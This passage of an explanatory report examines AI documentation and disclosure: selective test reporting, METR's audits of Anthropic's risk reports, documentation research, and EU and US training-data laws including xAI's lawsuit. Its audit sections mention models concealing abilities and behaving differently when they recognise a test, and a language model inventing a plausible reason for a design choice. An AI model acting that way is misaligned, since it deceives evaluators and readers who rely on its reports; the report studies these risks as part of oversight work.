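The score is also weak evidence of whether a company behaves well. In 2024 several companies gained points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data. The statement is useful, but another company could have earned the same points by describing how it employs thousands of people to do this work. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher, so some of the difference in scores reflects how much effort companies put into the Index.

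Several indicators cover purposes, such as why a developer processed its data in a certain way or generated artificial data. No indicator is devoted to the options a developer considered and rejected, and a company could score 95 without mentioning any. Selbst and Barocas thought these options were among the most useful things a court could learn.

The hypothetical lender could use the Index to compare the companies behind different language models. But the Index has no information about the vendor that turned one of those models into an assistant for rating incomes, or about the lender's own credit model, where most of the choices that affect its applicants are made.

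### Errors and selective testing

Some false statements in AI documentation are honest mistakes. Winecoff and Bogen report that developers short of time copy passages from other systems' documents, even when they do not apply. Others write everything up at the end and misremember what they did. Pepe and colleagues (2024) found that some public documents give the wrong licence, so a company relying on them could unknowingly break the terms of the real one. In research by Hind and colleagues (2019), practitioners who misunderstood how bias arises wrote in their documentation that it was not relevant to their work, which would mislead a reader more than an empty field.

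A developer can also mislead readers with correct figures, because it decides which tests to run and which to report. Suppose the assistant that rates incomes is wrong 7% of the time, and its vendor tests it on ten separate samples of 200 applicants. The results will vary by chance, and the best will typically show an error rate of about 4%. If the vendor publishes only that result, every number on its card will be true, but the lender will get nearly twice as many wrong ratings as it expects. The vendor may not mean to deceive anyone, since an engineer might sincerely think of the other nine tests as practice runs.

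A careful reader can notice when two figures in a document contradict each other, but to find a test that the document never mentions, someone has to compare the published account with what the developer knows.

### METR's checks on Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has made such comparisons at Anthropic. The company's risk reports explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One danger they cover is that AI could automate research and development, including the development of better AI, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could oversee it.

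In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. That judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A survey that small leaves a lot of doubt, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. METR (2026) also objected to how the survey framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

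METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to support that conclusion, and a reader who checked only whether the prediction came true would have missed this.

The August 2026 report had a subtler fault. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have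 been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it understated the matter by leaving out important doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out that possibility from the public wording.

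On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. Most of the team judged that, by October, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone suggested a factor of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

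Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

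Anthropic's reason is plausible, since faster progress at rival companies would add to the danger being assessed. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material they could safely have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in exchange for getting the report, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give Congress, which has the power to ask further questions, the full evidence without giving it to competitors.

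METR's caution was also easy to lose in retelling. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Documents, queries and inside access

What an auditor can find depends on what the company lets her see, and METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows the effect of different kinds of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

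The part they reviewed concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on this subject on eight claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Someone with only the document can assess whether the claims together support the conclusion and whether the evidence for each is relevant, but has to take the test results on trust. The report also contains a review by Claude, but Claude is the company's own model and so not an outside auditor.

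Querying a model gives an auditor evidence that the company did not write. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, though it occasionally misread complicated instructions. METR could not establish the limit of the model's abilities because that would have required additional, even harder tasks. Solving a hard task sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, which may be much greater. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk report.

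An auditor can test a model and still depend mostly on the company for information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and could read the model's written reasoning. But it based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

METR had much deeper access for the November assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers about what the numbers meant. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it include models the public had never seen. The acceleration was harder to detect without them.

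| Access | What the auditor can check | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion | Tests the developer left out; errors in the results |
| Querying the model | How the model responds to cases she chooses | Abilities her tests did not reach; why the developer built the model as it did |
| Inside access | Whether public statements match internal evidence | Records the company declines to provide or never made |

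The same comparison works for the lender. An auditor could learn from the lender's card that nobody had tested the system on seasonal workers. If she could query the system, she could submit the same invented applicant twice, once with a steady salary and once with the same yearly income from seasonal jobs, and compare the scores. With access to the lender's files, she could find out how often loan officers override the score, and perhaps discover an abandoned version of the model that treated seasonal workers better. She would learn something from each kind of access that she could not learn from the others. METR had extensive records in the autumn but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores for them.

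Access also comes with conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, it could redact non-public information and decline individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and had the right to disclose that redactions existed. That right is valuable because readers who don't know that evidence is missing won't know to discount the conclusion.

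### Informing users

Most readers of AI documents are less determined than METR. They are engineers, managers and customers with other work to do. Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, studied 37 proposed forms of AI documentation and 22 papers with evidence about how people write and use such documentation. They identified four ways documentation might help: informing users, helping teams talk to each other, prompting ethical reflection, and improving practice generally. They describe the evidence for these benefits as mixed.

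Evaluation of the proposals is also thin. For 26 of the 37, the only evaluation was a completed example of the form, and four had no evaluation. A completed example shows that the form can be filled in, but not that it helps anyone.

Most obviously, a document can warn a team that a model or dataset is unsuitable. It can also keep the team from building a product on data that company policy or the law forbids it to use. But the people who would benefit are usually not the ones who have to write the document. If the lender's analyst spends a day describing her data, she saves time for a colleague she may never meet.

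Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners about documenting data. The practitioners saw benefits and thought these might be worth the effort, but their employers seldom rewarded the work. They thought documentation mattered less to their evaluations and promotions than building products did, and tended to give it priority only when a regulation or a client required it. Some left questions blank rather than track down the answers. Others recorded what their own team needed and left out things an outsider would not know.

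Readers may struggle even with a carefully written document. Crisan and colleagues (2022) asked people without technical training to assess a model's risks using its documentation, and a significant proportion could not identify the model's basic purpose. An applicant reading the lender's card might have the same trouble. Winecoff and Bogen cite several studies in which people understood a model better when they could try it themselves. The lender could, for instance, put a form on its website where an applicant changes the number of missed payments and sees how her score changes.

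### Helping teams talk to each other

Practitioners often use documents to prepare for a conversation. Heger and colleagues found that many people glance through whatever exists and then arrange a meeting with the developers. Liao and colleagues (2023) report that user interface designers similarly prefer to question data scientists directly. Documents used this way can still be useful. A loan officer who has read that the model counts missed payments can ask the analyst whether it allows for time in hospital, a question she could not have asked otherwise.

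Writing documentation can also start such conversations. Winecoff and Bogen describe teams that used the process to discuss what they meant by gender before deciding how to label it in a dataset. When Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) developed a form for healthcare data, the machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while the medical experts wanted to know how staff had made the diagnoses and collected the data. A form designed only by the machine-learning experts might have omitted what a doctor needs to judge the data.

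Documentation works best inside one organisation, where readers can ask the people who wrote it what they meant. If a lender's staff do not understand a sentence in the language model's system card, they can ask the vendor, but the vendor probably did not write it either. The developer's engineers are two companies away, and the developer may have thousands of other customers. The lender then has to rely on the document alone, although its writers could not foresee what the lender would want to know. The more companies there are between the developer and the lender, the more the lender depends on the document and the less likely the document is to cover the lender's case.

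### Prompting ethical reflection

Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering the questions in a datasheet would make people think. Boyd (2021) tested whether reading one would too, in an experiment where some practitioners received documentation with their dataset and others did not. Those who had it were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting, but the others often recognised similar problems when asked about ethics directly.

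A datasheet therefore seems to act largely as a reminder. That is still useful, because an analyst in an ordinary office has no researcher nearby to ask about ethics, but a manager who routinely asked the question might achieve much the same result. Participants in the experiment also struggled to come up with a concrete plan for dealing with the problems they had noticed, whether or not they had the documentation.

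A lack of training may be part of the explanation. Heger and colleagues found that practitioners often failed to connect the questions on a form with risks to people. An analyst who reads that 76,000 of the lender's training loans went to group A and 4,000 to group B may see an ordinary fact about the data. She needs to know how models learn to realise that the lender's model may serve group B badly.

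Practitioners also hold back concerns they have. Some feel unqualified to speculate about how strangers might use their model, and some worry that listing ethical issues will make readers think someone has dealt with those issues. Winecoff and Bogen add that staff may fear legal or public relations trouble if outsiders see what they wrote.

Even a practitioner who knows what should change may not have the authority to change it. Miceli and colleagues (2021) studied how organisations documented data and found that business demands largely determined what went into the documents. The people labelling the data understood that identity is complicated, but the organisation still chose to sort people into racial categories that did not overlap. If the lender's analyst believes that predicting default is unfair to people who pay late but always pay, she can record her objection, but her manager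 can still leave the target variable as it is.

Boyd's participants were doing a research exercise, whereas the analyst would have a deadline and a superior, so acting on an ethical problem is probably even harder at work than in the laboratory. Shen and colleagues (2022) had better results when they treated documentation as a joint exercise with members of Wikipedia communities. Participants discussed what different groups wanted from a model and which compromises to accept, and they made better-informed decisions about the system. They were in an unusual position, however, because the system would affect their own community.

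### Improving practice

The broadest claim for documentation is that it makes an organisation better at its work. People who have to justify their choices may make them more carefully. A record of failed experiments can stop the next team from repeating them, and new employees can use documentation to learn how a system works after its creators have left. An auditor needs records to check how a company made its decisions.

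Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documents lead to better governance, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. Such evidence would be difficult to produce because a company that documents its models thoroughly probably also tests them thoroughly, so comparing it with a careless company would not show which habit made the difference. Researchers would need to introduce documentation in some teams and not others, then count the faults each group fixed before release.

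The interviews and laboratory studies show how ordinary inconveniences can make documentation worse. Heger and colleagues found information scattered among text files, internal websites and slide presentations, so staff had trouble finding it or knowing which version to trust. Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that people made more mistakes and were less likely to mention ethical issues when they had to write documentation in a separate program instead of in the tools they already used.

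Inaccurate documents can do lasting damage. If one analyst at the lender wrongly records that the income ratings have been tested on seasonal workers, a second may skip the test, and a third may cite both analysts to a regulator. Without the document, the second analyst would have had to ask whether the ratings had been tested.

### Cards written by software

Practitioners often ask for software to write as much of the documentation as possible. A program connected to the lender's files could count the training loans, list the features, calculate error rates for each group and record the date of the latest version. It could repeat this every time the analysts changed the model, which would prevent the common problem of outdated cards. It would also make fewer copying errors than a tired employee.

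If every card has the same fields, software can also act on the contents. The lender could set its system to request a review whenever the error rate for one group is more than twice the rate for another. The income assistant, with error rates of 5% for group A and 25% for group B, would trigger a review. Winecoff and Bogen warn that such rules can oversimplify. A rule that compares only groups A and B would not check the error rate for seasonal workers.

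Reasons are harder for software to document. The lender's files show that the target variable is falling ninety days behind within two years, but unless someone wrote it down, they don't show that the analysts chose it because they had incomplete records of the profit on each loan. A language model asked to complete the card could supply a sensible reason, such as that many lenders define default this way. That might be true and still have nothing to do with this decision, and a regulator who read it would have no cause to ask about profit.

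A language model can find the reason for a decision if the analysts discussed it in an email or a code comment. This saves someone a search, and a person who took part in the decision can confirm that the model's account is correct. Wan and colleagues found AI agents similarly useful for gathering information about companies, but still reviewed every item the agents found.

Gebru and colleagues object that automation spares people from thinking. This objection is strong for questions about purpose and possible harm, but weak for the number of rows in a table, because counting 80,000 loans by hand doesn't make anyone more thoughtful.

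Winecoff and Bogen point out that if software updates the figures and people have to update everything else, the explanations may go out of date while the numbers stay current. The card would then have a recent date but describe choices that the analysts had since reversed. One remedy would be for the lender's software to require a reason whenever an analyst changes the target variable or drops a feature, and to block publication of the card until she gives one. She could still type "industry standard", but she would be answering while she could remember why she made the choice.

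## Legal duties to disclose and what they achieve

Most of the documents described so far are voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have now made some of them compulsory.

| Law | Who must write | What | Who gets to read it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of systems for uses such as credit scoring and hiring | A technical file | Authorities, on request | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
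| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | A technical file, information for companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training data | Authorities, those companies and the public, respectively | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that the public can use | A summary of the training data | The public | January 2026 |
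| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety plans and reports on new models | The public | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety plans | The public | January 2027 |

The technical file for high-risk systems comes closest to what Selbst and Barocas wanted. A developer must write it before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, the tests, and the origin, selection and labelling of the training data. The developer must also record its main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what it designed the system to optimise. If the invented lender operated in the EU, it would have to write down why it defined default as falling ninety days behind, but it would not have to publish that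 explanation.

For credit scoring and hiring, this duty was due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it to December 2027. Developers of AI for products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, have until August 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. They should let the vendor of the lender's income assistant get information about the abilities and limits of the language model it builds on. The public gets only the summary of training data, which must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers of open models must complete it too. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training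 Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

The form has three parts: general facts about the model, a list of data sources, and the steps the developer took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Developers must name large public datasets, but can describe most private ones in general terms unless they are already publicly known. For text taken from websites, they must list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each, so a developer that used a million domains would name 100,000. Small companies can list fewer. Developers do not have to disclose how much of the training data came from each source, and they report the total amount of text or images only by picking one of three very broad ranges.

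California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. It sets no standard form for the summary. The law applies to systems released since 2022, but exempts those used only for security, only for flying aircraft, or only by federal agencies for defence and national security. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no exemption for small companies or for open models in general.

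SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The RAISE Act has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

None of the three state laws covers the lender's credit model, because it neither generates content nor poses a catastrophic risk. AB 2013 probably doesn't cover the income assistant either, because the lender's staff use it, not the public. A loan applicant in California could therefore read about the data used to train a public chatbot but learn nothing from these disclosures about the system that refused her a loan.

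### Finding out whether a company used a book

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws on training data can fail in three ways. A law may require too little disclosure to achieve its aim, it may go unenforced, or companies may comply without changing what they do.

The EU and California rules both aim, in part, to help people whose work was used as training data. A novelist, for example, may suspect that a company trained its language model on her book. Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that a copyright holder must prove such use to win in court, and needs to know about it even to negotiate a licence. Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of transparency, some of which would help the novelist much more than others.

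| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Types of source, size, cleaning | The company used books |
| Description of the supply chain | Who collected, sold or labelled the data | It bought some books and downloaded others |
| Membership access | A yes or no for any work she asks about | Whether the data include her book |
| Subset access | Part of the data | Usually nothing |
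| Full access | All the data | Whether the data include her book |

She needs at least membership access, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. Releasing a subset of the data usually reveals more, but it would help her less than membership access. If the company had used her book and released a random 1% of its books, she would have only a one in a hundred chance of finding hers.

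California requires developers to say whether their datasets include "any data protected by copyright". Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something, so the answer for almost any large collection of recent text is yes. A novelist can't learn from that answer whether a developer used her book.

The EU summary could give her better leads. If it names a public dataset, she may be able to search that dataset. If it lists the domain of a pirate library, she can check whether the library has her book, though she would still not know whether the company had kept that file. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, will not check whether a company used a particular work.

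She could also ask the model to continue a passage from her book, but the result wouldn't settle whether the model was trained on the book. A model can memorise text that it seldom or never reproduces, and a passage it does reproduce may have come from a review that quoted it. Researchers have even found that models can complete a text word for word when none of its phrases were in the training data. Membership access would have a related problem, because a company that searched only for exact wording could truthfully answer "no" even though it had trained on a translation.

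A writer who gets reliable confirmation that a model was trained on her book could still lose a copyright case, because US courts are still working out when training on copyrighted books is fair use, meaning that it needs no permission. If it is fair use, disclosure will not protect her.

Other aims need other kinds of disclosure. The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its data are. The lender's vendor could look at the list of domains, but it would need at least a large random sample to see whether the data represent people with irregular incomes. It might learn little even from that because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a developer can train a fair model on unbalanced data by giving rare examples more weight, and a biased one on balanced data. Error rates by group, as in a model card, would be more useful for this purpose than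 any description of the data.

AB 2013 became less specific as it went through the legislature. Early supporters wanted Californians to know what they were buying, and the California Labor Federation backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI. That last change excluded many of the hiring tools the Federation was worried about.

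### The example of food labels

People who want more disclosure from AI companies often cite nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues studied how well these labels work in the United States, where they first became widespread in 1973.

Enforcement has been weak. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture share most of the responsibility and define some claims differently. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

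Consumers can't sue under federal law, but competitors can. The juice maker POM Wonderful won a Supreme Court ruling that let it sue Coca-Cola over a drink labelled as pomegranate and blueberry. But competitors can't always be relied on to protect the truth, and the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over its own health claims. Some consumer groups have sued under state laws instead, which is expensive and has had little effect on labels overall.

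The comparison with food labels, if anything, understates how hard it is to check disclosures under AI laws. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can work out from a finished model how many data points its developer used or whether the people in the data consented. The FDA also employs many scientists, while few agencies have staff who understand AI.

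AB 2013 also does not say who should enforce it. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve topics as one violation, a company that ignored all of them would owe up to $30,000. A private person can sue only if the failure to disclose cost her money or property, and she cannot collect the penalty. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

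The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also order a developer to correct its summary.

Disclosure can also expose a developer to large legal claims, because naming a pirated source gives evidence to people who may sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Law360 reported in *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* that two publishers and a group of authors filed three lawsuits in November 2026 against the companies behind the Grok model. A $30,000 penalty is small compared with such claims, so it gives a company very little reason to be specific.

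### What companies have published

The EU duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, and Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series followed before the end of the year. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, reprints everything the three companies said about training data in the models' documentation. Each passage is a short paragraph at most. All three mention public information from the internet, data from other companies and data from users, but none names a dataset or website. All three companies had signed a voluntary code that committed them to publishing the summary.

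By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries that followed the official form. They had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded the five using 242 measures, which covered whether the information was clear and complete and whether people could use it to exercise their rights. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed and the other four passed. The best was for Apertus, an open model from Swiss researchers.

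Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can fill in the form, well-funded laboratories can too. Their argument is convincing about the amount of work involved, but teams that build open models have usually planned to share their sources from the start. A company that trained on pirated books has more to lose by disclosing its sources. The findings also come from the year in which the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so they show only how companies behaved when there was no penalty for failing to disclose.

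Companies have published more documents because of California's law, but these contain little new information. According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's disclosure is short and describes its sources in much the same terms as its GPT-5 documentation. Google published a single statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube, though it does admit there that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information.

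Anthropic's disclosure is the most detailed of the three, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compared it with the statute and found several gaps. The law requires companies to disclose the number of data points, and Anthropic answered that it trains on "billions of tokens", which are words or parts of words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" suggests a figure thousands of times too small. The law also requires companies to disclose when they collected the data. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model, did not give the dates.

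Other answers are too hedged to be wrong. When asked whether the data include aggregate consumer information, Anthropic replied that they may, to the extent that its sources contain it. Johnston also notes that the disclosure omits both the pirate libraries and the company's project to buy and scan printed books. He has no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so he may be mistaken about some of this. But authors learned about the downloads through a lawsuit that forced the company to hand over documents, and the disclosure published afterwards added nothing to what they knew.

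Johnston suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure, because a detector classified all of it as AI-generated and the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". A model given only the text of the law would produce general statements about what AI companies usually do, which is roughly what Anthropic published.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, which develops Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a brief disclosure the next day and argued that full compliance would force it to reveal more.

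xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, because the sources, size and purposes of its datasets are trade secrets and so count as property. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI objected that California exempts military systems from disclosure but not systems for creative writing. Finally, it argued that the law is too vague to follow.

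On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, he accepted that training data could be a trade secret. But xAI had not said that its datasets were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Its complaint also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. He criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He was also not persuaded that the law was vague, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

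The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. Courts usually apply a very strict test when a government forces someone to speak, but they are more lenient with commercial speech, such as facts about a product for sale. Bernal thought the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

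In its appeal, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It argued that rivals could use even a partial list of sources to work out which data to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has yet to identify a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, took the state's side. As it explains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it believes that large technology companies control what the public can find out about their systems, and that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate facts about products.

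The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

Both sides' arguments have a weakness. California's best answer on trade secrets is that the summaries are general, but the more general they are, the less they help anyone choose a product. xAI says the information is valuable to competitors and useless to customers. That could be true of a detailed recipe for cleaning and mixing data, which a rival could copy and few customers would understand, but it is less plausible for a list of sources. Open Future argues that the big developers all train on more or less everything they can get from the public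 internet, so complete summaries would reveal few secrets and mainly show how similar the companies are.

### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Publishing an accurate and detailed summary changes a company's conduct only if people understand the summary and act on it, and the company responds by improving its data. Shen and colleagues doubt each of these steps.

Most people would not read a complete account of a model's data. US mortgage borrowers receive so many disclosures, on up to 50 different forms, that they struggle to understand the risks, and predatory lending has continued. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to serve journalists, researchers and charities, who can explain the contents to others. Blankvoort and colleagues already do something similar by turning long summaries into grades.

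Someone who understands the summary may still have no acceptable alternative. If every good language model has been trained on copyrighted news articles, a customer who objects can't choose a good one that hasn't. The hypothetical lender's vendor would have the same problem if it compared two summaries and found that they listed nearly the same websites.

Companies may also respond in ways that satisfy the law without helping anyone. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods began to list it as an ingredient, because over-reporting sesame is less risky for a company than missing it. This left people with the allergy fewer foods they could safely choose. An AI developer that says its data "may" include personal information protects itself in a similar way. It could also comply by listing thousands of sources in no useful order.

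Nobody has yet shown that AB 2013 or the EU summary has led a developer to drop a source or pay an author. Both rules are recent, so the lack of evidence does not count heavily against them. But lawsuits have already produced a large payment. Disclosure will probably benefit authors most when it helps them bring a good claim.

### What the summaries leave out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a much more detailed list would tell people what is in a dataset but not why the developer put it there, and they need the reasons to challenge the decision. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic collect web pages with programs called crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that these settings can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A list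 of the resulting websites would show the imbalance, but not that somebody had chosen the settings or that other settings were possible.

Selbst and Barocas argue that a model's rules do not reveal the choices behind them, and legally required disclosures often have a similar limit. AB 2013 does require developers to say how their datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data. But a company can answer that it removed duplicates "to improve quality" without saying what else it considered. The EU's technical file for high-risk systems goes further and must include the reasons for the main design choices. The most useful answers will therefore be in a file that the public can't read, and developers have until at least December 2027 to write it.

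Orr also objects that people build datasets by trial and error, but the documentation, usually written afterwards, turns this into an orderly story. That objection would apply to this file too. Suppose the lender's analysts wanted to use rent payments, but the company selling the data went bankrupt, so they went ahead without them and the model did well enough. A year later, someone writes in the file that the team "selected features for their predictive value". A regulator who reads this won't know to ask whether another supplier now sells the data.

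Selbst and Barocas partly answer Orr's objection, because they expected lawyers and regulators to question the people behind the records. An engineer who has to testify may remember the bankruptcy. The objection applies more strongly to a summary on a website, because its readers have nobody to question. Keeping notes at the time of each decision would help in both cases, but neither AB 2013 nor the form for the EU summary requires it.

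### The argument for a modest start

Supporters of these laws can accept much of this criticism and still defend them as a beginning. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham compares AI transparency with financial reporting. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardised reports, and they left out banks and railways. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Investors found the reports useful and supported more of them. Accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the system, and Congress strengthened it after several crises. International accounting standards now apply in 168 countries.

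Disclosure does not automatically improve over time. Enforcement of food labelling was still weak more than thirty years after labels became widespread. Financial reporting differs in part because investors lose money when a company's accounts are false, so they have a strong reason to demand better accounts and pay people to check them. Few chatbot users have that much at stake in the training data, but authors and publishers do, and they are the most likely to press for stronger rules. Rejected loan applicants also have a great deal at stake, but they are scattered, and most do not know that a model was involved.

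The EU rules have more potential to develop than California's. They include a standard form, which makes companies easier to compare, and an office that can demand corrections. The Commission can also revise the form as it learns what people need. California would probably need a new law to achieve the same, and it may first have to defend its existing one.

In both places, enforcement could start with the vague answers. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose "whether" the data include personal information, and a company that replies that they "may" has not answered. If the state insisted on a yes or a no, the disclosure would still be short and would reveal no trade secret. But an employee or documents in a lawsuit could then expose a false answer, and the company would have to explain why it gave that answer.
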